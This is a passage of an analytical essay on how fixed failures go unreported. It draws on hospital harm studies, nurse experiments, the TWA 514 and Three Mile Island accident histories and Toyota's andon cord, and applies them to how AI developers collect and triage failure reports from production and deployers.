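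The inspector general asked hospitals about 266 harm events among Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% were absent from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and that the inspector general couldn't tell for another 16%. Hospitals had definitely captured 94 events, or about 35%. Most of those were found by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, so an event could count as captured even if no doctor or nurse had chosen to report it.

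HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, from 2012, looked only at incident reporting systems and estimated that they had captured 14% of harm to Medicare patients in a sample from October 2008. Staff didn't think another 61% of the events were reportable, and they didn't report the remaining 25% even though they normally reported events like those. The newer count, between a third and a half, also includes harm found through record reviews and monitoring, so the rise from 14% doesn't show that staff now report more. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of this work, says hospitals may have become better at capturing harm but still have limited information for making care safer.

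If 14% is closer to the true rate for voluntary reports, the formula gives 36 harms before detection instead of ten when people report none of their fixes. When they report 7% of fixes, it gives 3.4 instead of 2.7, so underreporting of harm matters much less.

Some of the harm that hospitals miss does not result from a failure in care. Physicians reviewed these events for HHS OIG (2022), the study that first identified them, and judged that better care could have prevented 43%. Some of the rest were side effects of proper treatment, from which a hospital might have learned little. Staff had not regarded 46% of the missed events as harm, and they may have been right about some of those. Fierce Healthcare also reports a result that is harder to defend: hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. In contrast, Hewitt and Chreim's interviewees believed that severity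 determined what went into the system.

Hospitals as institutions also fixed problems and forgot them. The inspector general had enough information to follow up on 48 of the captured events. Hospitals investigated 17 and changed something after 11. One reason they gave for not investigating was that the cause was "immediately known and remediated". People whose job is to look for patterns were reasoning as the nurse did about the illegible prescription.

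According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, but they reported only five of these. They reported seven others voluntarily. Other hospitals could therefore have learned from at most 12 of the 94 events, all of which involved patient harm. Near misses are presumably reported externally even less often.

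### Does fixing cause the silence?

These studies show that staff who fix a problem tend not to report it, though they don't establish that fixing it is the reason. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson watched were fixing problems, but they were also short of time, and many doubted that anyone would listen. Any of these might have kept them from reporting.

Lack of time is a plausible reason that staff don't report the problems they fix. In the Harvard Gazette (2002), Tucker said that looking after patients left nurses with "nothing left over", and that hospitals had no mechanism for learning from individual failures. In a 2024 survey of 284,036 staff at 445 American hospitals, only 55% said they had enough colleagues to handle the workload, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. Fear may also contribute, since only 64% in the same survey said that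 leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes. AHRQ warns in its *SOPS Hospital Database* that hospitals submit these data voluntarily and do not represent the whole country. Fear also explains silence about one's own errors better than silence about a linen problem, for which nobody would blame the nurse.

A study by Pannick and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of a lack of feedback. It followed wards that introduced short daily briefings, in which doctors, nurses and therapists discussed what had gone wrong on the previous shift. A facilitator took unresolved problems to managers and reported back. Staff began to notice problems they had stopped seeing. One senior nurse started asking why a patient had waited three days for a heart scan, and said she hadn't seen the importance of such delays before. The briefings also prompted new formal incident reports, although some leaders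 had feared they would replace them. The hospital also hired another technician for heart scans.

Staff could fix problems as easily after the briefings as before, and the wards were still short-staffed. So some of the earlier failure to report must have come from a slow reporting system that gave staff no feedback, not from fixing problems or overwork. The evidence is limited because the briefings, the facilitator and the feedback arrived together, the programme's leader was one of the researchers, and the staff who took part in the study were mostly enthusiasts. Some problems also still went unreported. After one team discovered that a patient had missed antibiotics, a doctor asked whether somebody should file a report, but nobody did.

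The best evidence on the act of fixing comes from randomised experiments. Tucker (2012), in *Fostering Organizational Learning*, set up mock medication stations at nursing conferences and asked hospital nurses to prepare drugs for three fictitious patients. Each station lacked a heart pill and an insulin syringe. Nurses could use risky substitutes, such as another patient's pill or a syringe marked in the wrong units. In the three main experiments, they could also fetch the right items from a pharmacy table. At the end, Tucker invited all the nurses to write down ideas for improvement.

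Tucker chose this setting to remove time pressure and unresponsive managers, yet 52% of the 79 nurses in the first main experiment neither spoke up about the missing items nor wrote a suggestion. Across all three experiments, 199 nurses encountered the problems, but only 8% wrote about the pill and 12% about the syringe. Nurses evidently can stay silent even without the pressures of a real ward. But these nurses were spending 20 minutes at a table they would never use again, which gave them a reason to say nothing that a ward nurse doesn't have. Tucker tried to give some of them a stake by offering a $5 charity donation if the next group did well, but this made no difference.

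In another of the experiments, Tucker varied how hard the fix was. Some nurses worked beside the pharmacy table, while others had to walk about 160 feet there and back. The odds of writing a suggestion were about 25 times higher for the distant group. That number is very imprecise because the experiment had only 70 nurses, but they clearly reported less when the fix was easier. The pilot fits this pattern. It had no pharmacy table, and 23 of 25 nurses asked the experimenter for something, compared with 37% once Tucker added the table. This comparison wasn't randomised, and most of the nurses in the pilot just wanted the missing item. Still, when a nurse asks for a missing syringe, someone else learns that syringes are missing, which doesn't happen if the nurse quietly fetches one.

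So fixing problems does cause some of the failure to report them, by removing the need to ask, but staff can still report a problem they have fixed. In the remaining experiment, 27 nurses watched a three-minute video about a hospital where everyone's job included finding and removing waste, and 26 watched one about drawing up insulin. The fix was equally easy for both groups, yet 17 nurses in the first group wrote a suggestion, compared with four in the second. The nurses may have inferred from the first video what the researchers hoped to see, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the session. Even so, the result suggests that what people see as their job can matter as much as how easily they can fix the problem.

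Making fixes harder would be a dangerous way to get more reports. Nurses far from the pharmacy used the risky substitutes more often, and nurses who used them made more insulin errors, including tenfold overdoses. Tucker (2016), in *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees’ Response to Operational Failures*, added an experiment in which some nurses had easy access to the person responsible for the supplies. When the fix was difficult, nurses with that access were more likely to follow the rules. Tucker concludes that hospitals can deliberately make workarounds difficult if they also give staff this kind of help. Understaffed hospitals would find it much easier to make workarounds difficult than to provide the help.

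## Accident histories: warnings that stayed where they were resolved

The hospital studies traced what happened after a fix, but usually lost track of it inside the hospital. Accident investigators start from a disaster and look for earlier occasions when somebody met the same failure and avoided disaster, so they can often show how far the warning was passed on. In two American cases from the 1970s, people did report the earlier failure, but the information was lost after they reported it.

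### Two descents towards Dulles

On 1 December 1974, strong crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. The controller cleared the Boeing 727 to approach runway 12 when it was 44 nautical miles from the airport, and gave no minimum altitude. The crew immediately began descending to 1,800 feet, which was safe only after a point called Round Hill, much closer to the runway. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

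The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded that the pilots and the controller had misunderstood each other. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), pilots had become used to controllers steering them by radar and keeping them clear of hills. The crew believed the controller would not clear them for the approach until their path was clear of obstacles. The controller thought the flight was navigating for itself and would follow the chart. The chart's side view left out Round Hill and the higher minimum altitudes before it. The captain noticed a 3,400-foot minimum for a route on the chart's overhead view, but decided it didn't apply because he was not on that route.

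Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies the airline as United. Its captain had seen 1,800 feet on the chart's side view and descended. The crew landed normally without taking any corrective action, and realised how early they had descended only when they reviewed the chart afterwards.

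They did report it, through a programme the airline had started in January 1974 that let pilots report hazards anonymously and without punishment. The airline investigated the October report and contacted the control tower at Dulles, which belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The airline's representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and monitor the flights on radar if they had time. The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all did so correctly. This was a weak test, since a pilot who knows that a colleague has misread a chart will probably take more care than one preparing to land in cloud. But the airline decided it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent a notice to its own crews, reminding them that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own and that they should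 check the other minimum altitudes before descending.

TWA's crew did not receive that notice. In NASA's usual account, no system existed for passing such details to other airlines. The NTSB also found that the FAA had no formal way for pilots and controllers to report unsafe procedures around airports, and witnesses said people kept quiet for fear of punishment. The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs.

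However, the FAA had heard about the problem years before. The US Air Force questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the agency about clearances that gave no altitude, and called the situation potentially disastrous. That December the FAA warned its controllers that pilots might misinterpret such clearances, but it cancelled the notice the following June. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they hadn't known of any potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB found this contrary to the evidence.

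The missing step was therefore different for each warning. United's crew reported the near miss and the airline analysed it, though not very thoroughly, but distributed the warning only within the company. The more general warning reached the FAA, which could change the procedure for everybody but failed to analyse the warning properly or act on it. According to NASA's 1996 account, the FAA "was notified" of United's near miss too, but from the NTSB's description, this seems to have meant a conversation with the local tower. The FAA did not require controllers to give altitude restrictions with clearances of this kind until after the accident.

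About half an hour before the crash, a different airline's crew received a similar clearance and asked the controller for the minimum altitude. The controller gave it and offered to guide them in by radar, and they landed safely. The NTSB cited this as the right way to respond to doubt. But it was another local fix, which protected one aircraft and left the procedure unchanged for the next.

### The valve at Davis-Besse

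On 24 September 1977, a loss of water to a steam generator at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio left the reactor's cooling water less able to shed heat. The water expanded and its pressure rose until a relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The gauge showed the level rising, which normally means the system has plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps although the reactor was losing coolant. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was happening and shut a second valve behind the first. By then the pressure had fallen from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch. The reactor had been running at less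 than a tenth of full power, which left a wide margin for error, and it suffered no serious damage.

Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. This reactor was close to full power. Its operators also trusted the level gauge and throttled the pumps, and more than two hours passed before anybody closed the second valve. Much of the core melted. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 incident, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events started out almost identically.

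Bert Dunn, who managed Babcock & Wilcox's analysis of emergency cooling, warned in a February 1978 memo that the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse could have damaged the core if the plant had been at full power. He wanted the company to tell its customers when they could safely reduce the emergency flow. The department that dealt with customers worried that leaving the pumps on might fill the system completely and strain it, and asked another department to resolve the question. More than a year after Dunn's memo, the customers still had no new instructions. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that the warning "fell between the cracks" and that heeding it could have prevented the accident.

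Here reporting and analysis both worked, but distribution failed more than once. The relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company hadn't told its customers. In April 1978 the company received a report from an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, asking how operators would respond to a rising level and falling pressure. The company took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on. The Kemeny Commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also disregarded earlier warnings.

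*The Anatomy of Incident Reporting*, a book chapter on how reporting systems divide up their work, recommends that whoever receives a report record in writing why they are pursuing or dropping it. This might have helped at Babcock & Wilcox, where nobody decided to drop Dunn's warning. Requiring someone to sign for that decision would at least have made the delay visible.

Better distribution might still not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened the reports from other plants. A report could take months to reach the right person, then wait several more for an employee in the training department to review it. Operators got one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants.

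The plant's own relief valve had also stuck open a year before the accident, and the company responded by installing an indicator light in the control room. The Kemeny Commission found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, not whether the valve had closed. This local fix left the cause in place, and on the day of the accident it added to the operators' confusion by giving them a reason to think the valve was shut.

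### The andon cord

In both cases, recovering from the failure and telling others about it were separate jobs, and the second depended on somebody finding time later. Toyota's assembly lines combine them. A worker who notices a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls a cord above the line or presses a button. This plays a tune and lights up the workstation's number on an overhead board called an andon. A team leader walks over while the car keeps moving. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the leader cancels the call and the line never stops. Otherwise, that section of the line halts until the problem is solved.

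The worker still gets an immediate fix, and asking for it automatically alerts someone else to the failure, so the company doesn't have to rely on the worker to volunteer a report at the end of a shift. Repeated calls from one workstation also show the team leader where to look for a cause.

The usual evidence for the cord comes from a car plant in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984 with many of the same workers and Toyota's methods, and within a few years its cars had about as few defects as those from a comparable Toyota plant in Japan. This is good evidence that the workers hadn't been the problem, but much weaker evidence for the cord, because Toyota also changed the training, management and organisation of work, and nobody ran the same plant without the cord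 for comparison.

Tucker's experiment on nurses' access to the person responsible for supplies is better-controlled evidence for one part of the system, the quick arrival of help. It doesn't show that quick help leads anyone to remove the cause of the problem.

The crew that questioned its clearance over Dulles acted much like a Toyota worker pulling an andon cord. The controller answered within moments, but another aircraft still crashed half an hour later. On a Toyota line, the team leader who answers the call works for the company that designed the process and can get it changed. The Dulles controller could give one crew an altitude but could not rewrite the national procedure. An andon cord therefore works best inside a single organisation, and a warning that has to reach another company needs someone to pass it on.

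### Choosing cases by how they ended

These two accidents make a persuasive case for sharing near misses partly because of how they became famous. Investigators looked for United's October flight because TWA's crashed in December. If Flight 514 had cleared the ridge by 200 feet, the earlier near miss would probably have stayed in one airline's files, along with any number of others that led to nothing. Because these cases were chosen by their outcome, they show that a lost warning can precede a disaster but not how often that happens.

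Estimating risk from a count that stops at the first accident gives too high a figure on average. The nine stuck valves and the accident that followed make one accident in ten failures, or a risk of 10% per failure. If the true risk were 2% per failure and every failure were independent, estimates made this way would average 8%. The bias gets worse when the valve itself is chosen because of the accident. Many other plant components failed repeatedly but were never the subject of a report to the president.

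Hindsight also makes the important warning look more obvious than it was. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The Kemeny Commission's findings on Babcock & Wilcox do not include how many other safety concerns were circulating in the company in 1978, or how many of them proved groundless. Even an official whose staff had responded to the Davis-Besse incident recalled taking several weeks after the Three Mile Island accident to notice that the two were similar.

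Experts can also disagree about what the warning should have been. Two of the NTSB's five members dissented from its finding on Flight 514. They thought the controller had failed to apply the existing rules and the pilot had failed to follow the chart or ask, and they saw no misunderstanding over terms. A bulletin based on the majority's theory would have told pilots what a clearance meant, while one based on the minority's would have told controllers to follow their handbook.

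No one can know whether a warning would have worked, either. The TWA captain had a chart showing 3,400 feet and convinced himself to disregard it, and he might have done the same with United's notice. The notice may also have saved a United crew that winter, but no investigator would have had a reason to find out. Successful warnings leave little evidence, which biases these histories in the opposite direction and makes sharing look less useful than it is.

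### Reactors, charts and language models

Shared design is the closest parallel with AI. The incident at Davis-Besse could have served as a warning for Three Mile Island because both plants had the same maker, similar equipment and operators who misread the same gauge. Deployers of the same language model may have even more in common, so a near miss at one is evidence about the others.

The timing carries over less well to AI. Dunn's warning was still useful 13 months later because the reactors hadn't changed. Developers now replace or update models within months, so a warning that took 13 months might describe a model nobody uses any more. A slow reporting system could still help with flaws that persist across versions, but someone would have to test the new version to find out whether the old warning applied.

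AI failures are also harder to recognise as repeats. A valve that sticks open is the same fault in Ohio and Pennsylvania, and both crews over Dulles misread the same printed number. A model may drop a negation from one sentence but keep it when a doctor words the same point slightly differently. Dunn understood the reactor well enough to explain the danger from one near miss. A developer with one bad summary may be unable to tell a recurring flaw from a one-off error, especially if the report doesn't include the original text.

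With the text of the request, though, the developer can run it thousands of times, with small changes in wording, and measure how often the failure returns. Babcock & Wilcox did not have that option, because nobody could have repeated the Davis-Besse incident at full power to see whether the core would melt.

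## Does more reporting make organisations safer?

United's crew and Babcock & Wilcox's analyst both reported what they had learned, but the accidents still happened. Critics of incident reporting in healthcare think reports usually achieve this little. Hospitals have been asking staff to report more for about 25 years, and the critics doubt that this has made patients much safer. If the critics are right, persuading people to report the AI failures they fix could mainly produce paperwork.

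*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* gives the usual argument for reporting near misses, which is that many near misses normally precede a serious accident and share its causes, and that the people who were there know details they might soon forget. The second premise is hard to dispute, but the first is less secure because the errors staff catch may differ from the ones they miss.

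### Forty-seven filing cabinets

Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that healthcare copied the wrong part of aviation's system and that "we collect too much and do too little". Reformers hoped for what they called an "orange wire" response, in which somebody finds a defective wire in one aircraft and the whole industry quickly checks for it. Aviation could do this because it had spent decades building up routine investigations and had people whose job was to act on them. Hospitals built the forms and databases without much of this capacity to investigate and act. Macrae compares the result to the 47 four-drawer filing cabinets of past investigations that British Airways had in 1989, which nobody could have searched for trends without a very large staff.

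In England's National Reporting and Learning System, since replaced by the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, about a fifth of 1.7 million recorded incidents were falls. Hospitals already understand falls fairly well and could have counted these some 340,000 incidents in other ways. Macrae would rather keep the reporting system for serious, unusual or surprising events. He notes that airline safety investigators worry about receiving too many reports.

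Hospitals also tend to treat the number of reports as a measure of safety. A high number may mean that staff feel free to speak up, but if they keep reporting the same event, nobody has removed its cause. A falling number could mean that care has improved or that staff have given up on reporting. *Incident reporting and patient safety* calls monthly counts largely uninformative, except as a measure of staff's willingness to report. *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) summarises Kaveh Shojania's criticisms, including that the counts lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which the incident could have happened. He also points out that a hospital can comply with a requirement to have a reporting system without following up the reports.

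Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, promoted a "No Reports" campaign. According to Hewitt and Chreim, he argued that analysts may receive far too many reports and that hospitals already deal quickly with the most serious harm through risk managers and senior staff. On this view, reporting overwhelms people with minor events and adds little to the response to the worst ones.

### What a report costs

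A writer on The Health Care Blog (2009) estimated that staff at one American hospital spent $1.6 million worth of time a year writing, reading, analysing and acting on reports, at $60 an hour. In a rough extrapolation from that hospital, the writer put the national total at 30 million reports, 40 million hours and $2.4 billion, or 80 minutes and $80 for each report. The writer's main complaint was that the work mostly yielded no useful insights, which would be a problem even if reporting cost half as much.

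Erik Mayer, who led a review of the English system at Imperial College London, told Medical Xpress (2016) that staff may report as few as 5% of patient safety incidents. If 1.7 million reports were 5% of the total, full reporting would produce 34 million. At 80 minutes each, they would occupy about 25,000 people full time, though many of the extra reports would be trivial and quicker to handle. Mayer also said that the system had no standard way to code or group the reports it already received, so twenty times as many would have made dangerous trends harder to find.

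The nurse who told Hewitt and Chreim that staff would "drown in paperwork" was also right about how much time reporting would take. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study encountered six or seven failures per shift. If each report took ten minutes, reporting them all would take more than an hour, about twice the 33 minutes the nurses lost to coping with them.

Investigations take even more time. Senior healthcare leaders interviewed for *Investigating the investigations* said they were labour-intensive, took staff away from clinical duties and often had unrealistic deadlines. They also said that the recommendations did not stop the same type of incident from happening again, and that investigators looked at similar incidents separately, never as a group. An AI developer would be doing the same if it treated five reports of a dropped negation as unrelated complaints.

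### Adaptation as a source of safety

Resilience researchers have a different objection. They observe that complex work rarely goes as its procedures assume. A colleague may be ill, a drug may be out of stock, or a patient may have two conditions that call for opposite treatments. People adjust all day, and their adjustments are the main reason things usually go well. A nurse who picks up the wrong bag of fluid, notices and puts it back has kept the patient safe, and a manager who sees only an error has misunderstood how the ward works. These researchers call the traditional study of failures Safety-I and the study of everyday successful work Safety-II.

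If they are right, reporting can do harm in two ways. It can distract the people whose attention prevents accidents. It can also prompt managers to add a rule or a check after each failure, which leaves staff less room to adjust next time. Suppose doctors at a hospital correct AI-drafted notes quickly and well. If they report 50 corrections, the hospital might require a second signature on every note, and the delays could do more harm than the original errors.

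Sujan and Furniss (2015) share some of this scepticism, describing incident reporting as struggling to turn health services such as the NHS into organisations that learn. However, they discuss two newer ways of collecting experience rather than concluding that hospitals should stop. One of these monitors risks before anything has gone wrong.

The resilience argument is a convincing reason to protect people's ability to fix problems. It is a weaker reason for not recording the fixes, because some adjustments are responses to problems that need not exist. For example, nurses may become skilled at finding wet swabs, but it would be better to keep the swabs in stock.

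Resilience can even be a reason to report. Hewitt and Chreim quote Franklin and colleagues (2014), who argue that reports of incidents without harm can help monitor how resilient healthcare processes are. If pharmacists catch a dangerous order 40 times a year, the hospital needs their reports to know that its last safeguard works and how often it relies on that safeguard.

### What evaluations have found

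In their systematic review, *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety*, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) found little evidence that reporting systems identified hazards better than other methods of detecting errors. The systems helped hospitals improve their processes of care, but there was little sign that patients fared better as a result. Hewitt, Chreim and Forster cite a Canadian comparison in which reporting missed most incidents, as it did in the American counts of patient harm. The Canadian system contained only 15% of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts.

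A lack of evidence for better outcomes is not strong evidence that reporting fails. Hospitals introduced these systems alongside many other reforms, which makes the effect of reporting hard to isolate, and the accidents that matter most are too rare for a single hospital to measure a change. The number of reported incidents is useless as a measure of safety because a successful system may increase it. Still, supporters might have hoped for better results after so many years and so much expense.

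Some of the best evidence for reporting concerns accidents too rare for one hospital to study. Vinca alkaloids are cancer drugs that doctors inject into a vein. Injecting one into the fluid around the spine is usually fatal, but few hospitals ever see it happen. Franklin and colleagues used national incident reports to identify failures in the steps that could lead to such an accident. A hospital that learned only from its own cases would have to wait for a death, possibly for decades. A deployer that sees one dropped negation a year is in a similar position. However, the reports only located the weaknesses, and hospitals still had to repair them.

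Macrae accepts that there are successes too. His examples of learning from serious incidents include a 2008 national notice about hydrogen peroxide in the water supply for dialysis patients. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* says that analysing more than 60,000 incident reports enriched its authors' work on safety in primary care. It attributes this to a structured analysis of the free text, covering what happened, what contributed and what might prevent it. It also agrees with Macrae that such analysis is the exception, and that most hospitals collect too much and do too little with it.

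Hewitt, Chreim and Forster interviewed 85 staff in two divisions of one Ontario hospital. Their comparison is more useful than most because both divisions had the same software. The divisions were obstetrics and neonatology, and general internal medicine, where Hewitt and Chreim had found that most staff fixed problems and forgot them.

| | General internal medicine | Obstetrics and neonatology |
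|---|---|---|
| Typical report | An event with a bad outcome | A communication problem or near miss |
| Who investigated | An individual manager | A team from several professions |
| Feedback to staff | Limited | Through several channels |
| Link from reports to changes | Ambiguous | Clear |

Buying a better reporting system would not have removed these differences. But Hewitt and colleagues don't claim that team investigations alone explain them. Obstetric staff also worked under a greater threat of litigation, had trained together across professions and had introduced the reporting system themselves, while managers had imposed it on general medicine. The study relied on interviews, so it doesn't establish that mothers and babies were safer.

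Pannick and colleagues came closer to testing outcomes when they studied ward briefings as part of a controlled trial with seven teams at two London hospitals. Under the existing reporting system, even simple problems could wait many weeks for a review, and managers did little about reports of incidents that caused no harm. Patients had fewer excess days in hospital where teams carried out the briefings faithfully, but briefings that were carried out poorly may have made teams' performance worse. Some of this difference could reflect the teams themselves, since a well-run ward is more likely to follow a new procedure properly. Even so, asking people for their concerns and then handling them badly may be worse than not asking.

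The people who built the reporting systems largely agree with their critics about what went wrong. *Patient safety incident reporting* (Mitchell, Schuster and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with 11 international experts, some of whom had helped write the original American recommendations or had run national systems. The experts blamed poor sorting and analysis of reports, too little visible action, weak funding, doctors' lack of involvement and poor use of electronic records. A shortage of reports was not among their five main explanations, although getting doctors involved would presumably increase the number.

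Front-line staff have similar complaints. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* classified 65 comments from 52 healthcare workers who saw shortcomings in how their employers handled reports. The most common complaint, made in 19 comments, was that reports rarely led to concrete change. Another 12 comments were about never hearing what had happened to a report. The comments came only from workers who saw shortcomings, so they don't show how common such failures are. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that a lack of feedback discourages reporting. An organisation that collects more reports than it can answer may therefore end up receiving fewer.

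### When an extra report is worth nothing

Suppose an AI developer's reviewers have 100 hours a month to read and investigate reports from deployers. Reading a report takes six minutes. One report in 50 points to a flaw worth investigating, and an investigation takes five hours. For now, assume that each of these reports concerns a different flaw. The numbers are illustrative.

With 500 reports a month, the reviewers spend 50 hours reading and 50 hours investigating ten flaws. Up to this point, every 50 extra reports lead to one more investigation. If the reviewers read everything before investigating, every 50 reports beyond 500 take five hours to read, leaving time for one fewer investigation. At 1,000 reports, they have no time left to investigate. If they instead stop reading after 500, they still investigate ten flaws, and the extra reports make no difference.

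Suppose software screens the reports first, passing on 90% of those that matter and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. These accuracy figures are assumptions, but a language model can do this screening in minutes at little cost.

| Reports a month | Reports that matter | Flaws investigated if reviewers read everything first | Flaws investigated if reviewers stop reading in time | Flaws investigated if software sorts first |
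|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 750 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 18.6 |

When there are few reports, the software does slight harm, because it discards some that the reviewers would have had time to read. At 1,000 reports it helps a lot. By 2,000 its benefit has almost stopped growing, because investigations take up nearly all of the reviewers' time. The reviewers could do at most 20 investigations a month, even if perfect software left them nothing to read.

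Grouping reports raises this limit much more. Suppose the 20 important reports out of 1,000 describe only four flaws, with five reports each. Reviewers who take reports one at a time would spend 90 hours investigating the same four flaws repeatedly. If the software also recognises which reports belong together, reviewers need only four investigations, which take 20 hours. They can use the rest of the month to get the flaws removed and tell people what they found. They can also send one reply to everybody who reported the same flaw, which makes replying feasible.

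Software also introduces the risk of discarding every report of a flaw, because reports of the same flaw resemble each other. Software that classifies a missing "not" as a typing error could discard all five reports of dropped negations every month. If it instead missed one report in ten at random, the chance of missing all five would be one in 100,000. Reviewers can guard against this risk by reading a random sample of the discarded reports. Reading 100 a month would take ten hours and give them about a 43% chance of seeing at least one of the five, or 82% over three months. A developer should be especially careful about sorting reports with the same model that the reports are about, because a model that drops negations from medical notes might also drop them from complaints.

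Macrae's advice to keep hospital reports short needs some adjustment for AI failures. He argues that early accounts are often wrong and that investigators can establish the facts later by talking to those involved. An AI developer usually can't do that, so it depends on reports that include the original request and the faulty output.

If rerunning the request cut an investigation from five hours to one, the same reviewers and software could handle about 4,000 reports a month and investigate 73 flaws, even without grouping, but someone would still have to remove those flaws.

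The critics are therefore right that collecting more reports does not in itself make an organisation safer. More reports help only where somebody can group them, investigate the important ones and reply. A developer with a backlog of unread reports would gain more from adding a reviewer than from urging its customers to report more.

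## Studies of AI in production: how failures are found and fixed

Studies of AI in everyday use mostly rely on records that somebody chose to make, such as engineers' incident tickets, public bug reports and reports to regulators. Few involve watching people at work, which the researchers on hospital wards did. Microsoft has one of the most detailed collections of records.

### How Microsoft's engineers hear of failures

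*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents in Microsoft's AI services, including the one that gives businesses access to OpenAI's GPT models. The records cover hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. The paper gives only percentages and relative times because company policy prevented it from including exact counts.

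People detected 38.3% of these incidents, and automatic monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people detected 13.7%. The difference was partly because the AI services were new. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of software.

Better monitors may not close the whole gap, though. Chen and colleagues describe one that raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. A call that returns a fluent but wrong answer doesn't count as failed. The dropped negation in the worked example occurs once in 20,000 tasks, so even a monitor that could recognise it wouldn't raise an alarm at that threshold unless the flaw became more than 800 times as common. Users often had to report bad output themselves. Bad output and malfunctioning content filters together made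 up 14.5% of the high-severity incidents.

Human reports were also less likely than the monitors' alerts to be false alarms (6.6% compared with 11.0%). But they were harder to act on, because a person who sees gibberish can't tell what caused it. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse as possible causes of unexpected output.

### What ended the incidents

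For high-severity incidents with a detailed account of the cause, Chen and colleagues classified whatever stopped the disruption.

| What ended the incident | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-hoc fix | 22.4% | Engineers block an abusive user |
| Recovery without help | 19.7% | The service retries and succeeds |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Engineers restore an earlier version |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% | Engineers raise a time limit |
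| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | Engineers add or restart machines |
| External fix | 10.0% | A customer rewrites a prompt or changes model |
| Code fix | 7.6% | Engineers strip out invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions |

Code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, nearly three times the share that ended with a code fix. Even if every code fix dealt with a code bug, engineers must have ended about two-thirds of the code-bug incidents in some other way. A code change takes time to design and test, so engineers with a deadline prefer something faster. The classification covers only this first step, such as rolling back a release, so engineers may have repaired the code later.

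Ad-hoc fixes were more common in Microsoft's other services, where they ended 54.7% of incidents, more than twice the share in the AI services. Chen and colleagues think AI incidents needed more elaborate repairs, which would also help explain why those incidents took about 1.7 times as long to end. So these figures don't support the idea that AI engineers are unusually fond of quick fixes.

The data also can't show how many failures people fixed without recording them, because every incident in the study had a ticket. Even when an engineer improvised a fix, they and their colleagues had a record of the problem. Customers who rewrote their own prompts without contacting Microsoft would be missing from the data. Low-severity incidents stayed open longest because engineers gave them low priority, and a draft that someone had corrected would probably have been one of these.

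### What deployers and users pass on

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build existing models into their own software, surveyed 86 others, and classified 874 entries in the AI Incident Database. Eleven of the interviewees described refining a model or prompt until the results improved, and seven filtered the model's inputs or outputs.

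One interviewee worked on speech recognition for children in rural areas. To improve recognition of rural accents, the team collected recordings with local organisations and trained its own copy of the model further. This helped the children who used that product, but anyone else who started from the original model would have had to do the same work.

Gao and colleagues list 15 practices for dealing with failures. None involves telling the model's developer or data suppliers about a failure, although half of the interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models and data to prevent failures. The closest practice is collecting feedback from the deployer's own users, which brings reports only as far as the deployer. It had the lowest average score of the practices in the survey, 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 4, and 12.8% of respondents never did it.

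This suggests, but doesn't prove, that deployers never report failures. The interviewers asked what people would do after identifying a failure, so reporting could have come up, but interviewees might not have thought an occasional email to a supplier was worth mentioning. The survey couldn't correct this omission because it covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had named. Ignorance of the problem seems unlikely to explain the lack of reporting, since unreliable models featured in 50.3% of the database incidents and survey respondents rated the importance of reliability at 4.27 out of 5 on average.

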